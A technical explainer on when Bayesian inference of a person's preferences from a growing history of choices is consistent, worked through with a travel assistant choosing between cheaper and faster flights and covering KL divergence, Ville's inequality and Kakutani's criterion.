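# Consistency of preference inference: when a growing history of choices reveals what a person prefers

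## What is inferred, and what it means for the inference to be consistent

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from a record of their choices. Economists do it with purchases, streaming services do it with viewing histories, and a travel assistant can do it with the flights its customer accepts and rejects. The learner, meaning whoever or whatever does the inferring, sees only the options and the choices. A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to the preferences the person might have and updates them after every choice. The inference is consistent if the probability assigned to wrong preferences goes to zero as the record grows without limit.

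Consistency is a property of the long run only, so a consistent learner can still be badly wrong after ten choices, or after ten thousand. It is still a reasonable minimum requirement, because a learner without it may stay wrong however many choices it observes. *Convergence to the Truth* (Lin, 2024) reviews convergentism, a tradition in the philosophy of science that grew out of this idea. Convergentists, from C. S. Peirce on, judge methods of inference by whether they reach the truth across a range of possible scenarios.

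### The set-up

On occasion i, the user picks one option, cᵢ, from a set Oᵢ. The history hₙ consists of the pairs (O₁, c₁), …, (Oₙ, cₙ). The learner assumes that the choices reflect a latent preference θ, which stays the same throughout. The form of θ depends on the application. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), it is a list of weights, one for each attribute of a product. One version of the method in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) sorts users into a finite number of types, so θ is the label of a type. The prior is the learner's probability distribution over θ before any choices, and the posterior is its distribution after seeing hₙ.

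Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a version of the problem small enough to compute exactly. A simulated user chooses among three flights in each of five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and for each feature the user strongly or weakly prefers high or low values, or doesn't care. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, reuse the task and represent these preferences as weights of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A flight's score is the weighted sum of its four feature values, and the user always chooses the flight with the highest score. Five possible weights for each of four features give 625 combinations, but Qiu and colleagues have 624 possible users, presumably because they left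 out the one who is indifferent to every feature.

The ideal learner, the Bayesian Assistant, starts with equal probability on all 624 candidate sets of preferences and after each round rules out those that would have led to a different choice. It picked the user's favourite flight from new sets 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Five choices therefore leave a good deal of uncertainty, even when the user always chooses according to their preferences, the list of candidates is short and the calculation is exact.

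### From utility to choice probabilities

Users don't always choose what they prefer. Someone who usually picks the cheaper flight will sometimes pick the more expensive one, and a learner that rules out a possible preference after a single mismatch would soon rule out the true one. The learner therefore needs a choice model, a rule that gives the probability of each choice under each possible preference.

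Take a travel assistant whose customer keeps facing the same kind of decision: two flights, one cheaper and one faster. The assistant considers only two preferences. "Price-first" predicts that the user takes the cheaper flight with probability 0.8, "speed-first" with probability 0.4. (Speed-first is a mild preference. Such a user still goes cheap two times in five.)

Numbers like these usually come from utilities. A utility is a number attached to an option, higher for options the user likes better, and the logit model turns utilities into probabilities. For two options A and B,

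P(user takes A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(A) − u(B)])).

With β set to 1, the price-first user's 0.8 probability of choosing the cheaper flight means that its utility is 1.39 higher than the faster flight's. For the speed-first user, the cheaper flight's utility is 0.41 lower. The formula uses only the difference between utilities, so adding 100 to every utility does not change the probabilities.

The two-option form is called the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered independently in 1952. They also collect many ways to derive it, some from axioms about choice and at least one from the etiquette of pub pool. A common derivation adds random noise to each option's utility and assumes the user picks the option with the highest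 total. If the noise terms are independent and each follows the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the logit formula follows exactly.

The number β sets how closely choices follow utility. Its inverse, 1/β, is called the temperature, a term from physics, and a higher temperature means more random choices. At β = 0 the user picks between the two options at random, and as β grows without limit the user always takes the better option, like the users Qiu and colleagues simulated. For the price-first user, doubling β to 2 raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.94, and halving it to 0.5 lowers the probability to 0.67. The same β appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains chatbots on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard practice in that field treats β as one fixed number for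 the overall noisiness of the feedback.

With more than two options, each option's probability is proportional to exp(β × utility). The ratio between two options' probabilities therefore stays the same whatever else is on offer, which people have long complained about. If the price-first user is offered a second cheap flight, identical to the first except for the paint on the plane, the weights go from 4:1 to 4:4:1. The faster flight's probability drops from 20% to 11%, although the decision between cheap and fast hasn't changed. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, mention the textbook version of this problem, with red and blue buses, and say that researchers often use the model anyway because the mathematics is tractable.

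### One update by hand

Bayes' rule says how a choice should move the probabilities. Its handiest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed choice under one preference divided by its probability under the other. Say the assistant starts at odds of 1 to 1 and the user takes the cheaper flight. That choice has probability 0.8 under price-first and 0.4 under speed-first, so the ratio is 2. The odds become 2 to 1 in favour of price-first, which is a probability of 2/3.

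If the user had taken the faster flight, the ratio would have been 0.2/0.6, or 1/3, and the probability of price-first would have dropped to 1/4. The faster flight is the more informative of the two choices because the strength of the evidence depends on how much better one candidate predicted the choice than the other did. A choice that both candidates predict equally well leaves their probabilities unchanged, however likely that choice was.

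If the choices are independent of each other once the preference and the options are given, the ratios multiply. One cheap and one fast choice, in either order, take even odds to 2 × 1/3, or 2 to 3. Eight cheap choices and two fast ones take even odds to 2⁸ × (1/3)², about 28 to 1, or 97% for price-first. An assistant that began at 9 to 1 against price-first would reach only about 3 to 1 in favour after the same ten choices. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains. Each cheap choice adds 0.69 to the log-odds and each fast one subtracts 1.10, so the current log-odds are the prior log-odds plus the running total from the history.

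### Posterior consistency

The exact definition assumes that the user chooses according to a fixed true preference, θ₀. The posterior is consistent at θ₀ if, for every neighbourhood U of θ₀, the posterior probability of U given hₙ goes to 1 as n goes to infinity.

The definition uses neighbourhoods because preferences can vary continuously. Suppose θ is the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour, and the true amount is 40 dollars. A learner with a smooth posterior always gives probability zero to exactly 40, so the definition instead requires that any band around 40, however narrow, eventually take nearly all the probability. This applies to the band from 39 to 41, and also to the band from 39.9 to 40.1. Neighbourhoods aren't needed when the candidates form a list of separate values. Brand and Hendrey (2019), in *A taxonomy of estimator consistency on discrete estimation problems*,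 prove that when the candidates and the possible observations are countable, consistency amounts to the probability of θ₀ itself going to 1.

Consistency is defined at a particular preference θ₀, so a learner may be consistent if the user is price-first and not if the user is speed-first. The learner is Bayesian and treats the preference as uncertain, but the test of consistency is frequentist. It holds the preference fixed and covers all the histories that a user with that preference might produce.

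Those histories are random, so "goes to 1" needs a qualifier, and the literature uses two. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) requires convergence *almost surely*, meaning that the histories along which the posterior converges to the truth have total probability one. A price-first user could still take the faster flight every time, but the probability of doing so n times in a row is 0.2ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) starts from the weaker convergence *in probability*, meaning that for any threshold below 1, such as 0.99, the probability that the posterior on U exceeds it after n choices goes to 1 as n grows.

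Convergence in probability is weaker than almost-sure convergence, as a contrived example shows. A learner's posterior approaches certainty on the truth, except that at the nth choice it collapses for one round with probability 1/n, independently of earlier collapses. A collapse at any given late date is very unlikely, so the posterior converges in probability. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so almost every history contains infinitely many collapses, and the posterior does not converge almost surely. The difference should matter to anyone who relies on the learner every day from some late date on, though it may not matter to someone who consults it only once, at a late date.

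### Four things that are not posterior consistency

In everyday speech and much of economics, "consistent preferences" are transitive, meaning that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Transitivity is a property of the user. The logit model assumes a strong version of it. If A beats B at odds of 4 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 8 to 1. Fang and colleagues give rock–paper–scissors as the case where this fails, since no set of utilities can reproduce a cycle.

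A learner can be consistent even when a user's preferences are cyclic, but it has to estimate the choice probability for each pair separately instead of assigning each option a utility. For ten flights, that means estimating 45 numbers instead of 9, and the learner must keep seeing choices from every pair. If a user only ever chooses between the same two flights, the learner can never find out how the other eight rank, even if the user's preferences are transitive.

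A consistent point estimate, meaning a single best guess that converges to the truth, is more closely related to a consistent posterior. By Brand and Hendrey's results, when everything is countable, some consistent estimate exists exactly when the posterior is consistent. Picking the candidate with the highest posterior probability works in all such problems, but maximum likelihood, which ignores the prior and picks the candidate that best predicted the data, fails in some of them. A point estimate can also be accurate when the posterior is not. Suppose a user is indifferent to stops, so the true weight is 0, but the learner's prior allows only +1 and −1. If the posterior stays evenly split between them, its average is 0, which is exactly right, even though the posterior puts no probability near 0.

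Predicting the next choice well is also different from identifying the customer's preference. An assistant that is certain its customer is price-first will still mispredict one choice in five, because the customer chooses against that preference one time in five. An assistant can also predict very well without learning anything about which preference a user has, if the cheaper flight is always the faster one and both kinds of user take it.

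Recommendations reveal even less about the learner's posterior. In the flight task the score is a weighted sum, so the flight with the highest expected score depends only on the average weight the learner assigns to each feature. Two learners with very different posteriors but the same averages will recommend the same flight. This is one reason Tsvilodub and colleagues examined what their models encode internally as well as what they recommend.

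A learner can also be confident and wrong, because confidence describes only how concentrated the posterior is at a given moment, not whether it is concentrated on the true preference. Suppose the user is price-first and happens to take the faster flight on the first occasion. The assistant in the example would move from 50% to 25% on price-first. An assistant that assumed double the β, and so a much less error-prone user, would drop to about 8%, leaving it 92% sure of the wrong answer after a single choice. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows more generally that a higher assumed β concentrates the posterior on fewer candidates, and that when the person errs, the likelihood of the true preference falls exponentially in the assumed β. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, points out the extreme case, a prior that puts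 all its probability on one value, which makes the learner completely confident and unable to learn anything.

### What a guarantee needs

A guarantee of posterior consistency requires several conditions to hold together. The true preference must lie in the prior's support. It must also be identifiable, meaning that every other candidate predicts different choice probabilities in situations that occur in the history, and so implies a different distribution of histories. The history must keep supplying informative choices. The choice model must be correct, and the user's preference must not drift while the learner is collecting evidence about it.

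## Why wrong preferences lose probability

The simplest guarantee applies when the learner has a finite list of candidate preferences and the user faces the same kind of decision every time, like the traveller who keeps choosing between a cheaper and a faster flight. If the conditions above hold, each wrong candidate's probability goes to zero. The proof uses only Bayes' rule, a logarithm and the law of large numbers. Liang works through it for two possible states and two possible signals. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) uses the same argument for a learner that infers a causal graph by asking an expert which variables cause which.

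### The proof

Call the true preference θ₀ and pick one wrong candidate, θ₁. Write p(c) for the probability of choice c under θ₀ and q(c) for its probability under θ₁. Let R₀ be the prior odds of θ₁ against θ₀, and Rₙ the posterior odds after n choices. If the choices are independent given the preference, Bayes' rule gives

Rₙ = R₀ × [q(c₁)/p(c₁)] × [q(c₂)/p(c₂)] × … × [q(cₙ)/p(cₙ)].

The aim is to show that Rₙ goes to zero. As before, logarithms make the product a sum:

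ln Rₙ = ln R₀ + ln[q(c₁)/p(c₁)] + … + ln[q(cₙ)/p(cₙ)].

The user's preference is fixed and the decision is always of the same kind, so the terms after ln R₀ are independent draws from a single distribution. By the strong law of large numbers, the average of such draws converges to their expected value with probability one. The user makes choice c with probability p(c), so the expected value of each term is

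Σ p(c) ln[q(c)/p(c)] = −K, where K = Σ p(c) ln[p(c)/q(c)]

and the sums run over the possible choices. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the rival's predictions from the true ones. It measures how much better the true preference predicts than the rival does, in log-likelihood per choice, averaged over the choices the user really makes. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

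If K is positive, the sum behaves like −nK, so ln Rₙ goes to minus infinity for any finite ln R₀, and Rₙ goes to zero.

The total odds against θ₀ are the sum of the odds of each rival against θ₀. There are finitely many rivals and the odds of each go to zero, so the sum also goes to zero. The posterior probability of θ₀ is 1/(1 + that sum), so it goes to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* calls this induction by elimination, because the true hypothesis becomes highly probable as its rivals become improbable.

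The theorem is that ln Rₙ divided by n tends to −K, which people often summarise by saying that the odds fall roughly like exp(−nK). This limit allows ln Rₙ to differ from −nK by an amount that grows with n, provided that it grows more slowly than n, so the odds can differ from exp(−nK) by a very large factor.

### Why K is never negative

The proof would fail if K could be zero or negative for a rival with different predictions. It can't, and the reason is a property of the ratio q(c)/p(c). When the user chooses according to p, the expected value of this ratio is

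Σ p(c) × q(c)/p(c) = Σ q(c) = 1,

because the rival's probabilities add up to 1 like anyone else's. (This assumes that p gives every choice some probability, as the logit model does for any finite β.)

Liang uses Jensen's inequality here. Because the logarithm curve bends downwards, the average of the logarithms of some numbers is never higher than the logarithm of their average. The average of ln[q(c)/p(c)] is −K, and the logarithm of the average ratio is ln 1, or 0, so K is at least 0. K is zero only if the ratio doesn't vary, and since the ratio averages 1, it must then always be 1. So K is zero exactly when θ₀ and θ₁ predict the same probability for every choice.

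At the other extreme, K is infinite when the rival gives probability zero to a choice that the user sometimes makes. A single such choice rules the rival out permanently. All the learning in the flight task of Qiu and colleagues happens this way, because their simulated users never make mistakes.

### Twenty flights

Suppose the traveller really is price-first, and so takes the cheaper flight with probability 0.8. The rival, speed-first, puts that probability at 0.4. Then

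K = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) = 0.8 ln 2 + 0.2 ln(1/3) ≈ 0.335 nats.

The divergence depends on which preference is true. For a speed-first traveller with price-first as the rival, it is 0.4 ln(1/2) + 0.6 ln 3, about 0.382, so the assistant would learn slightly faster about that traveller than about a price-first one.

Over twenty choices, a price-first traveller takes the cheaper flight sixteen times on average. With the ratios of 2 and 1/3 from the earlier example, a history with exactly sixteen cheaper choices and four faster ones gives a likelihood ratio of

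2¹⁶/3⁴ = 65,536/81 ≈ 809.

This equals exp(20K) because the history contains the two choices in exactly the expected proportions. An assistant that started at even odds would now be 99.9% sure that its customer is price-first.

Most histories don't match the expected proportions, though, and replacing one cheaper choice with a faster one divides the ratio by six. The ratio is about 22 with fourteen cheaper choices out of twenty and about 29,000 with eighteen, and both counts are quite ordinary for this traveller. With twelve or fewer, the evidence favours speed-first, which happens to a price-first traveller about 3% of the time.

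Bonilla and colleagues turn the limit theorem into a guarantee for a fixed number of observations. They assume that K is positive and that no single observation can move the log-odds by more than some amount L. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, the log-odds of the rival after n informative observations are at most

ln R₀ − n(K − ε), where ε = L √(2 ln(1/α)/n).

The correction ε shrinks as n grows, so the exponential rate eventually dominates. In the travel example L is ln 3, and for 95% confidence ε stays above K until the 65th choice, so before that the bound guarantees no progress. After 100 choices it guarantees odds of about 700 to 1 for price-first from an even start, whereas a typical history would give hundreds of trillions to 1. The bound is this loose because it depends only on the size of the largest possible step, not on how rarely a price-first traveller's choices produce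 it.

### Where each premise enters

| Premise | Step of the proof that uses it |
|---|---|
| The true preference is among the candidates | Rₙ compares each rival with θ₀, so θ₀ has to be on the list. |
| Its prior probability is positive | R₀ has this probability in its denominator. If it is zero, R₀ is infinite and so is every later Rₙ. |
| The choices are independent given the preference | Bayes' rule multiplies separate likelihood ratios, and the law of large numbers averages independent terms. |
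| The choice model is correct | The expected value of each term uses p twice, once for what the user does and once for what the learner predicts under θ₀. |
| The preference is fixed and the situations are alike | The law of large numbers needs every term to come from the same distribution. |
| The rival's predictions differ from the true ones | This makes K greater than zero. |
| The list of candidates is finite | The odds of all the rivals go to zero together only if there are finitely many to add up. |

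The choice model is the easiest of these to overlook. If the user's actual choice frequencies differ from the p the learner assumes for θ₀, the expected value of a term is no longer −K and can be positive. If it is positive, the odds would move steadily towards the wrong preference.

Two of the premises can be relaxed. The options can change from one occasion to the next, making some choices more informative than others, as long as the total information grows fast enough. The list of candidate preferences can also be infinite, but this requires extra conditions, because each rival's odds can shrink while the sum of those odds does not.

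To satisfy the premise about differing predictions, Bonilla and colleagues assume that the expert is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one. This assumption is sufficient, but stronger than the proof requires. An expert who usually got the direction of cause and effect backwards would be just as informative, provided that the learner knew this and had the right probabilities. Similarly, a learner can learn from a customer who makes many mistakes, as long as its choice model describes those mistakes correctly.

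### How the prior washes out

The prior appears in the proof only as the constant ln R₀, alongside a sum that grows without limit. Suppose the travel assistant starts with odds of 99 to 1 against price-first, perhaps because nearly all its earlier customers were in a hurry. After the same sixteen cheaper and four faster choices, the odds are 809/99, or about 8 to 1 in favour of price-first. This gives price-first a probability of 89%, compared with 99.9% for the assistant that started with an even prior.

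At the average rate of K = 0.335 nats per choice, the learner needs (ln 99)/K, or about 14, choices to make up for prior odds of 99 to 1 against the true preference. Odds of a million to one take about 41 choices. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the prior odds, so even an extreme prior delays the learner by a fairly modest number of choices when K is this large.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example with a coin. Someone initially thinks the coin is 100 times more likely to be fair than to be biased so that it lands heads three times in four. After 72 heads in 100 tosses, the likelihood ratio favours the biased coin by nearly 18,000 to 1, so the posterior odds are about 178 to 1 for the biased coin. The entry adds that such a refutation is strong but not absolute, since further tosses could reverse it.

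Two learners with different priors also come to agree. Both add the same evidence to different starting points, so their log-odds keep differing by the same constant, but the difference between their probabilities shrinks toward zero. If the traveller's next twenty choices are like the first twenty, the two assistants end up at 99.9998% and 99.98%. *Essays on Learning and Induction* describes a more general result, in which two Bayesians who share their observations are both certain in advance that their posteriors will merge, provided they agree on which events have probability zero.

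Two assistants that both left the true preference off their lists can still converge on the same wrong answer, so agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The proof above establishes more than agreement because it calculates each term's expected value under the true preference.

### How far a history can mislead

The theorem concerns the limit and gives little information about how wrong the learner may get before then. A second result addresses this, starting from the fact that the ratio q(c)/p(c) averages 1 when the user chooses according to p.

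In the travel example, a cheaper choice halves the likelihood ratio for speed-first against price-first, and a faster choice triples it. If the traveller is price-first, the expected multiplier is 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 3 = 1, so the ratio's expected value after the next choice equals its current value. A martingale is a process with this property. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves that the posterior odds of a false model against the true one, which are the likelihood ratio times a constant, also have this property.

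The proof shows that the ratio goes to zero, even though its expected value stays at exactly 1. After twenty choices, the ratio is typically around 1/809. About 60% of its expected value comes from histories in which the traveller chooses the faster flight at least twelve times. A price-first traveller produces such a history about once in ten thousand times, and the ratio is then above 2,000. As the history grows, the average stays at 1 because of increasingly rare cases with increasingly large ratios.

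In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain the ratio as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each choice as if q were true, at the odds that p implies. If p is true, the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, then limits the gambler's luck. For any c of at least 1, the probability that the ratio ever reaches c, even in an endless history, is at most 1/c.

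The proof for likelihood ratios is short. By definition, each history that stops when the ratio first reaches c is at least c times as probable under q as under p. No two of these histories can happen together, so their probabilities under q add up to at most 1. Their probabilities under p therefore add up to at most 1/c.

The inequality allows temporary misleading runs. Suppose the assistant starts at even odds and the traveller is price-first. The chance that the assistant is ever at least 75% sure of speed-first is at most one in three. The actual chance is about 28%, and most of that comes from the one in five price-first travellers who take the faster flight on the first occasion. These runs end because the ratio goes to zero with probability one.

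Strong confidence in the wrong preference is much rarer. The chance that the same assistant ever becomes 99% sure of speed-first is at most 1 in 99. This limit applies to the whole history, so it holds even if someone watches the posterior and stops when it suits them. Suppose a travel company would like its customers to be speed-first, because express tickets cost more. It checks the odds after every choice and stops collecting data as soon as they reach 20 to 1 for speed-first. If the customer is price-first, the odds reach that level at most one time in twenty, however long the company waits. Ramdas and colleagues contrast this with the usual test of statistical significance, where a researcher who keeps adding data until the result is significant will eventually get a significant result. The statistician Francis Anscombe called that "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954.

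The gap between the true probability and 1/c depends mostly on how far the ratio overshoots c when it crosses. According to *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024), the inequality is exact only if there is no overshoot. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (De la Peña, Ly and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the gap. In one of its examples, put in terms of flights, the user picks at random and the rival preference predicts the cheaper flight nine times in ten. The ratio reaches 20 within fifty choices with probability 3.5%, against a limit of 5%, and overshoot accounts for nearly all of the difference. If the rival predicts the cheaper flight only six times in ten, the probability is about 3% within 150 choices, and most of the gap comes from histories in which the ratio is still below 20 but hasn't yet fallen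 close to zero.

The inequality limits how far the evidence is likely to mislead an assistant, but it can't correct a bad prior. An assistant that starts at 99 to 1 against the truth is 99% sure of the wrong answer before it sees any choices. With any number of candidates, the chance that the probability of the true preference ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. If an assistant starts with a hundred equally likely candidates, the true one has a probability of 1%, and the chance that this ever falls to 0.1% is at most one in ten.

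Ville's inequality requires fewer assumptions than the convergence proof. The two preferences don't have to predict different choices, because if they predict the same ones, the ratio stays at 1. The choice model does have to be right, though. If the traveller actually took the cheaper flight 60% of the time, the expected multiplier would be 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × 3 = 1.5, and the limit would no longer apply.

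## How different two preferences must look

The proof requires K to be positive, but it works equally well for a large K and a tiny one. In practice the size of K determines how long the learner has to wait. Against speed-first, the expected evidence reached 99 to 1 after about 14 choices. Suppose instead that the rival is a slightly milder version of price-first, which predicts the cheaper flight with probability 0.75 instead of 0.8. Then

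K = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.75) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.25) ≈ 0.0070 nats,

and the assistant needs (ln 99)/K, or about 656 choices. A customer who flies once a month would take 55 years to supply them.

The gap between the predictions is eight times smaller than before, but the history must be nearly fifty times longer. For a small gap g around a true probability p, K is roughly g²/[2p(1 − p)], so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of choices needed. A rival that predicts 0.775 takes about 2,500 choices.

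These figures describe average evidence, and actual histories vary widely around the average. If the assistant starts at even odds and picks the more probable of price-first and speed-first after 14 choices, it will be wrong about 5% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 1% takes 30 choices, or about 1,500 if the rival predicts 0.75.

Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, give a formula for this number that is accurate to within a factor of four. It uses the overlap between the two sets of predictions,

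ρ = Σ √(p(c) q(c)),

which is 1 when the predictions are identical and 0 when no choice is possible under both. For even prior odds and an error rate δ of at most 1/32, the number of choices required lies between a quarter of ln(1/2δ)/ln(1/ρ) and the whole of it. For a 1% error that gives 11 to 43 choices against speed-first, where ρ is 0.912, and 544 to 2,176 against the milder rival, where ρ is 0.998.

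### Questions with obvious answers

A long history of choices can contain very little evidence about what a person prefers. If one flight is both cheaper and faster, travellers who put price first and travellers who put speed first may be equally likely to take it, and a thousand such choices then leave the posterior unchanged. A choice between two flights that differ only in their departure gate is equally uninformative, even though its outcome is much harder to predict.

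A choice with a nearly obvious answer gives the learner little evidence, even when the candidate preferences disagree substantially about utility. Suppose two preferences assign utility differences of 5 and 4 to the same pair of flights. In the logit model with β = 1, they predict that the person will choose the first flight with probability 99.3% and 98.2%, and K is about 0.005. If the differences are 0.5 and −0.5, the preferences still differ by 1, but the predictions are 62% and 38% and K is about 0.12, so the learner gets about 26 times as much evidence from the closer decision.

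The form of the feedback can also make the answer to a question obvious. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) gives an example in which a learner sees random samples, each labeled good or bad. Every candidate implies that all the samples are good, so the labels add no information. Asking which of two samples is better adds information, because the answer differs between candidates. A five-star rating system in which everyone gives five stars has much the same problem.

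A set of questions can also be informative about some differences between preferences and not others. If every pair of flights trades price against duration, the assistant may learn that trade-off precisely and still know little about stops. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) simulates this with noisy choices between lotteries. Some of its question sets have a full-rank information matrix, meaning that together the questions test every difference among the utilities, while other sets leave some differences untested. The full-rank sets reached the same accuracy with fewer questions. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix measures the evidence about the difference the questions test worst, so it is a better guide to progress than the number of questions.

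### What temperature does to the evidence

How much a choice reveals also depends on how closely choices follow utility. The table shows how many choices it takes for the expected evidence to reach 99 to 1 when the user is price-first. It keeps the utilities fixed, varies β, and assumes the learner knows β.

| β | Against speed-first | Against the milder price-first rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | about 1,970 |
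| 1 | 14 | 656 |
| 2 | 5 | about 420 |
| 4 | 3 | about 1,180 |

The less random the user's choices are, the easier it is to distinguish the user's preference from speed-first. The two preferences disagree about which flight is better, so one choice would be enough if the user never made mistakes. At high temperatures, K is roughly proportional to β².

The milder rival agrees with price-first that the cheaper flight is better, but not on how much better. A user who never makes mistakes takes the cheaper flight every time under either preference, so K falls back to zero as β grows. In a repeated choice between the same two flights, all the evidence about the strength of a preference comes from how often the user goes against it. The most informative user here is therefore moderately error-prone, with β close to 2.

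### When the questions are not all alike

Real histories mix informative questions with useless ones, so K changes from one occasion to the next. A positive K on every occasion isn't enough for consistency if the values shrink quickly. They could shrink this way when a travel site improves its offers until almost any customer would take the first flight on the list.

The exact condition uses the squared Hellinger distance between the two sets of predictions,

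H² = Σ (√p(c) − √q(c))² = 2 − 2ρ.

H² is 0 for identical predictions and 2 for predictions with no overlap. It is 0.176 between price-first and speed-first, and 0.0036 between price-first and its milder rival. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) lists the standard inequalities between such measures, including that H² never exceeds K. When the predictions are close, H² is about half of K.

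Shizuo Kakutani proved the criterion in 1948, and *Γ-convergence of Onsager-Machlup functionals. Part II* (2021) restates it compactly. The criterion assumes that the choices are independent given the preference, and that any choice possible under one preference is possible under the other. Hₜ² denotes the squared distance on occasion t. If the sum H₁² + H₂² + … is infinite, an endless history distinguishes the two preferences with probability one. If the sum is finite, no method can distinguish them with certainty, even with an endless history.

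Gubinelli (2021), in *Stochastic Processes*, gives a short proof. Let Mₙ be the likelihood ratio of the rival against the true preference after n choices. The proof uses the expected value of √Mₙ to determine whether Mₙ goes to zero, because the expected value of Mₙ is always 1, as the previous section showed. The expected value of √Mₙ equals the product of the overlaps, ρ₁ρ₂…ρₙ. Since each ρₜ is 1 − Hₜ²/2, this product goes to zero exactly when the sum of the Hₜ² is infinite.

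Dividing √Mₙ by this product gives another positive martingale, which converges to a finite limit. If the product goes to zero, then √Mₙ, which equals the product times this martingale, also goes to zero, and so does Mₙ. If the product converges to a positive limit, Mₙ converges to a random limit whose average is still 1. The posterior odds then settle at a finite, positive value, and the learner stays unsure forever.

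Gubinelli illustrates the criterion with a fair coin and a rival whose predictions approach ½ at a rate of t^−α, and leaves the critical α as an exercise. The same calculation works for flights. Suppose price-first always predicts 0.8, while its rival predicts 0.4 on the first occasion and then moves closer to 0.8. Hₜ² is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between the two predictions, so whether a growing history of choices can distinguish the two preferences depends on whether the squared gaps have a finite sum.

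If the gap is 0.4/t, the squares shrink like 1/t² and their sum is finite. An endless history then gives about 0.6 nats of expected evidence in total, less than two choices like the first would give. If the gap is 0.4/√t, the squares shrink like 1/t and their sum is infinite, so the assistant eventually becomes certain. However, the expected evidence grows only like half the logarithm of n, so the odds grow roughly like √n instead of exponentially, and reaching 99 to 1 takes about 21,000 choices. The critical value of α is therefore ½, and the assistant still succeeds at that value.

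The criterion adds up squared Hellinger distances, rather than the KL divergences used in the convergence proof, because a rare and very surprising choice can inflate K. Suppose that on each occasion t from the second onward, the true preference gives a luxury flight a probability of 1/t², and the rival gives it e^(−t²). K is then close to 1 nat on late occasions, so its sum is infinite. But half of all users with the true preference never take the luxury flight, and their histories slightly favour the rival. The squared Hellinger distances are close to 1/t², so their sum is finite and the criterion gives the right answer. If there is a fixed limit on how far one choice can move the log-odds, as in the travel example, the two sums are either both finite or both infinite.

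The simplest way to make the sum infinite is to repeat an informative question forever. Bonilla and colleagues guarantee that their causal learner converges if it asks about every ambiguous pair of variables infinitely often. This requirement is weak because the questions can be arbitrarily far apart. An assistant satisfies it by asking its customer the cheap-or-fast question on occasions 1, 10, 100 and so on, and useless questions the rest of the time, although the customer then makes the fourteenth informative choice on occasion ten trillion.

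The criterion has versions for other kinds of history. If the user gives numerical ratings, and the rival predicts the same random scatter around a mean that is off by hₜ on occasion t, then the sum of the hₜ² determines whether the learner can eventually tell the two preferences apart, under a regularity condition on the scatter. *Γ-convergence of Onsager-Machlup functionals* credits this result to Lawrence Shepp, who proved it in 1965. *On Kakutani's Dichotomy Theorem for Infinite Products of not Necessarily Independent Functions* (Ritter, 1979) extends the dichotomy beyond independent factors. This matters when a user's choice depends on earlier ones, for instance because they are tired of an airline. The learner then has to compare the two preferences' predictions for the next choice, given the whole history so far. Huttegger and colleagues build their main proof on the fact that the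 expected log-likelihood advantage of the true distribution grows at each step by exactly the KL divergence between these next-step predictions.

### When the evidence has to outweigh errors

So far the learner has known the right probabilities. If its probabilities are slightly wrong, each choice can add an error as well as some evidence, and the errors add up as fast as the evidence. Two papers on in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, derive conditions for this situation. The same mathematics describes a Bayesian learner working out which of several candidates produced a history.

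In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) assume that every training document comes from a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines what tends to follow what. A model that has learned the distribution of documents perfectly then has to infer the concept behind a prompt. But prompts don't look like documents. A biography moves from name to nationality to occupation, whereas a prompt made of examples jumps from one person's nationality to the next person's name. Such jumps are improbable under every concept, and may be more improbable under the true concept than under a rival.

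Their distinguishability condition requires, for every rival concept θ,

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim.

The left side is the evidence against θ from the k tokens (roughly, words) of one example, each judged given the tokens before it. The right side bounds the error from the way each example starts and from the delimiter, which separates examples. If the condition holds, the model's predictions converge to the best possible ones as the number of examples grows. Longer examples help because they add terms on the left while the errors stay the same size.

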